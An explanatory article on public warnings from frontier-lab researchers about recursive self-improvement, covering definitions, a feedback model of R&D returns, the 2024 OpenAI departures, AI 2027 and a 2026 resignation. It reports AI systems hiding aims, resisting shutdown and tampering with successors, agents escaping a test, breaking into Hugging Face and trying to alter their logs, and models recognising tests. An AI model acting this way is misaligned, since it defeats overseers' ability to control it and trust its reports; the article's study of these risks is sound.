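# Warnings about self-improving AI from researchers at frontier laboratories

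## What is self-improving AI, and what do laboratory researchers fear from it?

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that helps build better AI. The companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier laboratories. Their staff already use existing models to write much of the code for new ones. Since 2023, a growing number of current and former employees of these companies have publicly warned that the process could escape human control. By September 2026, the heads of the rival companies Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development because they feared AI could soon improve on its own and escape human control, according to a Reuters explainer in TimesLIVE.

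The idea of self-improving AI is older than the frontier laboratories. In the 1960s, the British mathematician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means*). Researchers now treat meeting this condition as a problem in its own right. They call it alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. A system that pursues something else is misaligned.

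Good's machine would today count as a superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in virtually every field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that packs years of advances into months or less. Either could happen without the other, since superintelligence might arrive slowly and an explosion might stop before producing it.

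### Weak and strong self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI), the term that causes the most confusion, means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. The definition does not specify how much of the work people still do. In the weak sense, any use of AI in building AI counts. In the strong sense, an AI system designs and trains its successor without people, and the successor does the same.

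The Associated Press article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, published in the Los Angeles Times, points out that companies use the term in both ways. In it, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, since developers use one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It adds that the company has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to Anthropic's much milder observation that AI was "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". Scientific American put Anthropic's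 threshold at "little human input", which falls between the two.

OpenAI uses the term "RSI" more loosely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the company's work towards RSI as AI helping to develop AI while people set priorities, assess results and decide what to deploy. OpenAI also writes of "full RSI", which it says it does not know how to reach safely, so it evidently recognises a partial kind too. Its stated milestones roughly match these two kinds. According to Fortune (2026), the "automated research intern" that OpenAI says it now has carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while the "automated AI researcher" it wants by March 2028 would set its own research questions with less supervision.

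A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun can be true in the weak sense that AI models help build their successors, but false in the strong sense that they do so without human involvement. Elon Musk described the weak form in March 2026 when he said that at xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", then clarified that the process was not yet fully automated. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic had described the strong form as a future in which each Claude model could be "built by the version before it, without human involvement". None of these three companies claims that the strong form has begun, and the warnings are mostly about the transition to it from the weak form.

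### The feared sequence

Researchers who worry about self-improving AI tend to describe four steps, each depending on an assumption that could be wrong.

AI systems first take over the coding in AI research, then the running of experiments, and eventually the choice of what to study, which assumes that they can learn to choose well. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be among the first kinds of work to be automated, because it is mostly digital, offers many clear measures of success and promises a large commercial advantage to whoever automates it. The doubts concern originality. The Reuters explainer cites a Princeton-led study in which leading AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf) managed the engineering but struggled to identify worthwhile scientific ideas. Thickstun says that attempts to have models train new models have brought minor improvements and no big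 creative leaps. In an interview reported in Shivam's *AI firms brace for self-improving autonomous systems*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says that self-improving systems have gained quickly at games, where anyone can measure the outcome, but that the real world is far messier.

Progress then speeds up because a laboratory can run many copies of a capable system at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models produce) a day. If a human researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens, that equals the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power as today's systems. But *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report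 from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The larger workforce must also more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, which the model below addresses.

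In the third step, testing and oversight fall behind. Shivam describes systems changing faster than safety checks and governance can follow. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they lose both chances to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. This step depends on safety work speeding up less than the work of making models more capable. That is far from obvious, since an automated researcher could also study alignment, which OpenAI gives as a reason for building one. But OpenAI also says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". One reason to expect a gap is that a developer can measure a gain in coding ability in an afternoon, while good behaviour when no one is watching is very hard to measure.

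Finally, researchers fear that a misaligned system could gain influence before anyone can correct it. In the standard illustration, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up converting all matter, including people, into paperclips. The machine needs no malice to do this. Almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system reason to acquire resources and to resist shutdown, because it cannot finish its task once it is switched off. Such a system might hide its aims, persuade people to give it more access, or tamper with the training of its successors so that they share its goals.

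More has to go wrong for this last step than for the others. Training has to leave a system with goals its developers did not intend, those goals have to persist across generations, and the system needs enough skill and access to act on them. There is partial evidence for some of this. Scribner reports research in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a hacking test coordinated with one another, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. Those agents were not building a successor, so the incident is relevant to whether developers can contain such systems but provides little evidence about self-improvement.

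Some researchers think the sequence could end in human extinction. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%.

The sequence also assumes that nobody stops it. A laboratory could decline to automate further, or wait for safety work to catch up. But according to Reuters, many researchers see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that believes in the danger still falls behind if it slows down alone. Chan and colleagues also discuss the fear that a state or company might escape the checks that rivals, courts and legislatures now place on its power if its AI obeyed it perfectly and was far ahead of everyone else's. That fear does not depend on the AI being misaligned.

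### How fast could the feedback run?

The second step, in which progress quickens, can be described with a simple calculation. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done on the problem so far, doubles once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call r the returns to R&D. For example, r is 1 if doubling the effort doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

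Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays constant. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the number of automated researchers the chips can run. It also makes the next doubling harder, because the easy discoveries have already been made. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

If r = 2 and researchers have done 100 units of work so far, efficiency doubles when the total reaches 141 units, and again at 200. The first doubling takes 41 units of work and the second 59, or about 1.41 times as many. Twice as many researchers are at work by then, so the second doubling takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or 0.71, times as long as the first. If r = 0.5, efficiency doubles at 400 units and again at 1,600. The second doubling takes four times as much work as the first and, with twice the workforce, twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1)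 times as long as the one before it. If the first takes 12 months, the series run as follows.

| r | Work needed, relative to the previous doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

Everything turns on whether r is above or below 1, and published estimates straddle that value once one counts their margins of error.

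The formula agrees with an example of the same feedback in Forethought's report, in which an imaginary AI system writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. These cases correspond to r of about 0.63 and 1.71, for which the formula gives factors of 1.5 and 0.75, matching the changes in doubling time from two months to three and to one and a half.

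Chan and colleagues use a more general formula, in which each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The exponent λ describes how output changes when more researchers work at the same time. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month, and the formula reduces to the simpler one. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1 and the acceleration is gentler. With r = 2 and λ = 0.5, for instance, the doublings take 12, 10 and 8.5 months. The threshold is r = 1 in both cases.

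Even if r is below 1, software could improve quickly for a while. Forethought considers a case where r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, assuming a huge automated workforce has already sped up progress. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress fades. By contrast, r = 2 with a first doubling of 12 months would imply an infinite number of doublings in about 41 months, which is impossible. r has to fall as software nears its physical limits, and nobody knows how far off those are.

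The model's most important omission is computing power for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might spend their time waiting to use them. Computing power was also growing fast during past software progress, so estimates of r from that period may credit researchers with gains that came from the chips. Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of its GPT-4 model from runs with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, more efficient software does not help, because it reduces the computing power needed for both equally. Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled because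 there is too little data.

The model also omits training time. Training a leading AI system can take three months or more, however many researchers are available. Developers could shorten the runs by spending part of each efficiency gain on speed (in Forethought's example, a thirtyfold gain might allow a run three times shorter and a system ten times larger), or they could keep improving a system after its main training. It is uncertain how much either would help. The model also assumes full automation. If a few tasks resist it, people will have to do them at human speed, which will delay the rest of the work.

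### Why insiders get a hearing

The companies hold much of the information that would settle these questions. Laboratories use new models internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues note that the automation of research could therefore advance far without outsiders seeing it. Existing reporting laws either cover such internal use poorly or do not specify which measurements a company must report. Even a good estimate of r would require figures on how laboratories divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

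The public therefore depends on what companies decide to publish and what employees decide to say. For example, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Scribner cites an OpenAI employee's claim that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments. An outsider could not have established either of these things. OpenAI's own *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside frontier laboratories.

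Inside knowledge helps laboratory researchers assess some parts of the sequence they fear better than others. Those who watch agents run experiments every day are well placed to judge how much of the research AI already does and whether testing is keeping up. But a laboratory's internal records can offer only hints about whether a future system would conceal its aims and avoid detection.

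## How did laboratory staff come to warn the public, from 2023 to early 2026?

Most early warnings from laboratory staff had little to do with self-improving AI. In 2023, scientists and executives warned about the dangers of AI in general, and in 2024 departing employees mostly complained about how OpenAI was run. Warnings began to focus on self-improvement when former employees started writing long forecasts. Even in February 2026, only one of the three people whose departures were widely reported mentioned it.

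### Hinton and the extinction statement, 2023

In early May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, where he was a vice president. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton, then 75, left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about digital intelligence. He had long assumed that computer models were weaker than the brain, but now saw that they had an advantage. Many copies of a model can run at once and share whatever any of them learns, whereas a person has to teach others slowly. Hinton told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away.

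Hinton's main fear was loss of control. Like Bostrom, he argued that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon seek more control, and self-improvement was one way it might gain it. Later that year, in CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, he said that AI systems might escape control "by writing their own computer code to modify themselves". This is close to the strong form of self-improvement, but he did not say how or when it might happen, and he stressed how uncertain he was.

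When the New York Times implied that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to criticise it, he replied that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly" (Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces the post). He did not have a remedy for those dangers. He told a conference that week that stopping AI development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this because companies and countries were competing.

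On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and the heads of three frontier laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. TIME contrasted the statement with a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. Musk had signed that letter, but the most powerful people at the AI companies had not.

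The statement probably attracted so many prominent people because signing it committed them to so little. It does not describe how extinction might happen, through self-improvement or otherwise, and it proposes no rule or pause. A chief executive could sign it and go on building the same systems. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

Lower-ranking employees spoke too, but at first only anonymously. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report that the US State Department had commissioned from a company called Gladstone AI. Gladstone AI had talked to more than 200 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. One employee feared that their laboratory could not contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it expected to build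 soon. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Someone with direct knowledge of practices at an unnamed laboratory, possibly the same one, thought it was adjusting its models to pass safety tests.

These were mostly complaints about company conduct, and outsiders could not check them. Gladstone withheld the names of people and companies and chose which remarks to print, so readers cannot tell how common such views were. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said many of the people who confided in his team had hesitated to go public because they would probably lose influence over later decisions.

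### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Within weeks, some OpenAI employees gave up that influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting there since 2022, resigned in April 2024. He wrote online that he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he also refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it.

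The best-known departures, in May, were those of Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They jointly led Superalignment, a team the company had set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, partly by automating alignment research. As Lawfare recounts, OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing power to the team, but Leike wrote on leaving that the team had been "struggling for compute". He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Sutskever, who had left a few days earlier, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. The company then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

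Leike's complaint was about company conduct, and it was easier to check than most because it involved a specific pledge. Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised computing power. Whistleblower Network News reports that five US senators wrote to Altman in July, and their first question was whether OpenAI still planned to honour the pledge (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Lawfare's contributor concluded more broadly that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. A broken promise to one team does not establish this, since some of its members moved to other teams and continued similar work.

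In August, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still at the company. He said those who left had not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". In his view the turning point was November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and quickly reinstated him, and three directors concerned with safety lost their seats. He also said that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about risk.

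The numbers are Kokotajlo's own estimate, and he acknowledged that he could not speak for everyone who had left. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the best-known name on Goldman's list, wrote when he moved to Anthropic that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research. Goldman also reports that leading AI researchers outside OpenAI, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought AGI was decades away and that the safety community exaggerated the threat.

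Steven Adler, who had led safety research at OpenAI, was less concerned with the company itself when he announced his departure in January 2025. He called himself "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", according to Fortune (2025). Speaking of AGI in general, he worried about a prisoner's dilemma in which rivals could cut corners to catch up with a responsible laboratory.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

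On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier laboratories published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, including four current OpenAI employees. Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name. Kokotajlo said the current OpenAI employees had stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, the NZ Herald reported. Hinton endorsed the letter, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

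The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements prevent them from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower laws are little help because they mainly protect reports of illegal activity. Much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

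1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding financial benefits that employees have already earned.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public too, provided that they protect trade secrets.
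4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these is the most demanding for a company, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it before going public.

All four principles concern company conduct. The signatories listed "loss of control of autonomous AI systems" among the risks, next to inequality and misinformation, but did not mention self-improvement. They also described no specific incident, possibly because of the agreements they objected to, so readers had to take the seriousness of their concerns on trust. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that readers would see in the letter whatever they already believed about the AI safety movement.

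An OpenAI spokesperson replied the same day that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Android Authority (2024). The company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, which Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) also mentions. Both were internal, whereas the signatories had asked for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent body. OpenAI had already begun removing some of the harsher terms from its departure agreements after the news site Vox reported on them in May.

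### Forecasts of automated AI research

Resignation posts gave departing staff little room to explain what they thought would happen. Two former OpenAI employees wrote long forecasts in which the automation of AI research was the central warning.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him that spring. He says the company's stated reason was a leak, and that he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers. He also says he had earlier angered managers by warning the board about weak security. The blogger thezvi, who relayed this account in *OpenAI #8*, noted that it was only Aschenbrenner's side. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

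Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train leading models roughly tripled each year and that better algorithms contributed a similar gain, so effective computing power grew about tenfold a year. If these trends continued to 2027, the gain would be about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, which could barely keep a story coherent, and GPT-4 in 2023. He thought it plausible that models could by then do the work of an AI researcher.

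He then estimated that laboratories would have enough chips to run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers. If this workforce sped up algorithmic progress tenfold, a decade of ordinary progress would arrive within a year. At the ordinary rate of half an order of magnitude a year, that is five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.

Aschenbrenner thought limited computing power for experiments was the most important of the obstacles he considered. He replied that automated researchers would make fewer errors and think for longer before using the chips. That is plausible, but nobody had measured how much it would help. His figure of 100 million is also at least as uncertain as Chan and colleagues' later estimate of 20 million for OpenAI alone.

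He warned that such a jump would leave very little time to solve alignment, but he did not ask anyone to slow down. He wanted laboratories to guard their secrets much better and expected the US government to take charge of the work, so that the United States would stay ahead of China.

Kokotajlo drew a different lesson, telling TIME in September 2024 that a "sane civilization" would not build such powerful technology until it better understood how to keep it safe. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and in April 2025 he published *AI 2027* with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and two others. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which decides to automate its own research first.

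The story measures the effect with a multiplier. If AI helps a company make three weeks' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in one week, the multiplier is 3. The multiplier rises as follows.

| Date in the scenario | What AI does at OpenBrain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Assists human programmers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Does much of the engineering, with people directing | 3 |
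| March 2027 | Codes better than any person | 4 |
| September 2027 | Does AI research better than any person | 50 |

In this account, superhuman coding speeds up research surprisingly little, because OpenBrain still lacks good research ideas and computing power for experiments. Most of the acceleration comes later, when AI can also judge what to study. The scenario therefore depends heavily on the ability that sceptics doubt most.

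By September 2027, OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the research, and they find evidence that their best system is misaligned and plans to build a successor loyal to itself. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, returns to a system that people can monitor, and keeps control, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

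AI 2027 presented 2027 as a plausible year for the events it describes, though Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved to 2028 by the time it was published. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable quantities, such as test scores, had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If the whole scenario unfolded at that pace, the superhuman coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive around March 2028.

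That is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, even though the authors graded it themselves. But it is little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because the scenario predicts mostly ordinary progress for 2025 and does not have AI greatly speeding up research until 2027.

### February 2026

Three people announced their departures from three companies within a few days. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team at Anthropic that studied safeguards against misuse, published his resignation letter on 9 February. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a set of connected crises. He said that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and within the organisation, to let values govern actions. He gave no example of this and did not mention self-improvement.

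Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, had a much more specific complaint. She resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in the New York Times. She argued that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they assumed it had nothing to sell them, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they had revealed. She compared this with Facebook's history of weakening its privacy promises. Her essay was about company conduct and did not discuss self-improving AI.

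Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, was the only one of the three to raise self-improvement. In his farewell post he predicted that recursive self-improvement loops would probably start within twelve months, but he did not say how much of the work people would still direct. He thanked Musk, looked forward to a hundredfold gain in productivity and said that 2026 would be a momentous year for the human species, and he did not present his prediction as a warning.

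News reports often presented these departures as a single wave of alarm, although one concerned advertising and another was largely enthusiastic. By February 2026, a researcher little known outside the field could post a letter and get the kind of coverage that had required a Turing Award winner or a chief executive in 2023.

Demands had also become more concrete, though they differed. The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted freedom to speak, Aschenbrenner wanted a government project and Hitzig wanted a different way of paying for chatbots. Hinton, who had no solution when he left Google, signed a statement in 2025 calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". According to CyberScoop, its signatories wanted the ban to stay in force until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely.

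## What happens when a researcher resigns and says why?

Seven months later, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic that day. His resignation drew by far the most attention of any. Unlike Sharma, he warned specifically about self-improving AI, and by the next day colleagues still at Anthropic had publicly agreed with him.

Accounts differ on the date of Coxon's post. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, gives Monday, and Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, remembers the post appearing moments before he sent out his Monday newsletter. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Coxon posted late on Tuesday, and an AFP interview with him, The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), gives 8 September, which was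 a Tuesday. X also encodes the time of posting in each post's number. The number of a colleague's reply, which Newton says came shortly after Coxon's post, corresponds to 6.27 pm on Tuesday in San Francisco.

### What Coxon claimed

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. His work made models more capable, whereas Leike and Sharma had worked on safety. According to Reporter.gr's Greek account of his Wall Street Journal interview, *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he said he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere.

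In his thread on X, he nevertheless accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". As Nolan reports, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He also said executives and senior researchers who chose their words carefully in the press had privately told him they were afraid (Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces the passage).

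The end of the thread was more hopeful than most headlines about it. In the full Turkish translation, Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon called himself optimistic about coordination. He thought warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability grows. He was less confident that a global race could be avoided, and thought avoiding one might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

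Coxon was worried about the strong form of self-improvement. In November he accused Anthropic of planning to begin recursive self-improvement as early as 2027. Every frontier laboratory already practises the weak form, so he evidently did not see that as the danger.

He said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His own forecast, which he gave to the Wall Street Journal, was that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He attached no probability to either claim.

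He offered little that an outsider could check. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to "cut corners". He did report at first hand that models recognise when researchers are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". His charge that neither company acts responsibly is therefore a judgement on their decision to join the race at all, which is harder to check than Leike's complaint about computing power.

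Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees receive none until they have worked there for six. He kept his shares in OpenAI. Most of his former colleagues had become multimillionaires by the time Anthropic went public in November, according to the French version of the AFP interview, Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

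### How the warning spread

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied on X on Tuesday evening. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it.

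Hubinger agreed with Coxon about what Anthropic's staff believe, but he did not say that the company was acting irresponsibly. His ten-year period runs to 2036, well beyond the end of the decade that Coxon had mentioned. The 10% is his own estimate, and he did not explain how he arrived at it. His admission about alignment is more informative, because he leads the team responsible for the problem and is in a good position to know whether a plan exists.

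Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, was the second employee to agree, though he stressed that he was not speaking for the company. According to Nolan, he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers have no reliable way to align their systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that a third employee, the safety researcher Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". All three work on safety, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Anthropic's capability staff think.

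Axios reported that Coxon's post had 115 million views by Wednesday. Newton later reported 159 million for the post and another 41 million for Hubinger's reply. The Associated Press wrote, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure is probably too high, since one person can view a post several times.

Newspapers and broadcasters then took the story beyond X. The Wall Street Journal had interviewed Coxon about his departure, Axios spoke to him on Wednesday about his equity, and on 17 September he appeared on American public television in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). By then he was commenting on events since his departure, as OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of unexpected behaviour by its models.

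Reporter.gr reported that Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation. Four days after the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development across the industry. He and other Anthropic executives had called for this before, so Coxon's resignation may not have prompted the essay.

### Why did this one travel further?

More senior people had warned of catastrophe before and reached far fewer readers. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike's resignation post in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's letter in its first 48 hours. He calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, which is an exaggeration. Leike wrote that OpenAI had neglected safety in favour of products, whereas Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone within a few years. Coxon's post may have spread further simply because its message was starker.

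Coxon's job may have helped. People expect safety researchers to worry, but he had spent three years making the systems more powerful, and he said so in his opening post. Not everyone seems to have noticed. Even Newton, who covers the industry, called Sharma "a fellow safety researcher", as if Coxon had been one too. Testing whether the job mattered would require a capability researcher who had resigned with a similar warning before the summer. The closest candidate is Jimmy Ba of xAI, but his farewell post was cheerful.

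Some commentators thought the replies mattered more than the resignation. Coxon's post at first made little impression on Newton, who found it striking that Hubinger endorsed it. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the resignation familiar and the responses shocking. But Hubinger had given such warnings for years. In a 2022 talk he guessed that an AI system that believed it could kill people would simply do so, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. When he said much the same thing four years later, it drew 41 million views, so his identity and his message cannot explain the difference. Part of the explanation must be Coxon's post, which led readers to the reply, and part what had happened in the meantime.

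In the summer before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into at least three organisations during tests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes OpenAI's week around the resignation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the Thursday before Coxon's post. On Sunday it announced its automated research intern, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On Tuesday, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems.

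Yet the incidents and announcements were not enough by themselves. In July, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter about pacing, but politicians responded far less than they did to Coxon. Pachocki, who was much better known than Coxon, raised similar concerns two days before him, but in milder terms and without resigning. This suggests that Coxon's bluntness or his resignation mattered in addition to good timing.

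These comparisons cannot separate the causes of the post's spread any further. The incidents and OpenAI's announcements were already in the news when Coxon posted, and Hubinger replied so soon afterwards that nobody can tell how far the post would have spread without him. Lichtenberg also points to growing hostility to data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents did not want companies to build them rapidly. This hostility may have made the public more willing to distrust AI companies, though many of the respondents were worried about their electricity bills.

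Luck may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can start one. Cascades spread true and false claims equally easily, so 159 million views are no reason to believe Coxon more than Sharma or Hinton.

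### What Coxon did next

Coxon's later statements drew smaller audiences and some mockery. On 9 November he spoke at Stanford University with the political scientist Robert Reich, who asked why he had kept his OpenAI shares. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later he promised to donate the shares' entire value to unnamed AI safety organisations.

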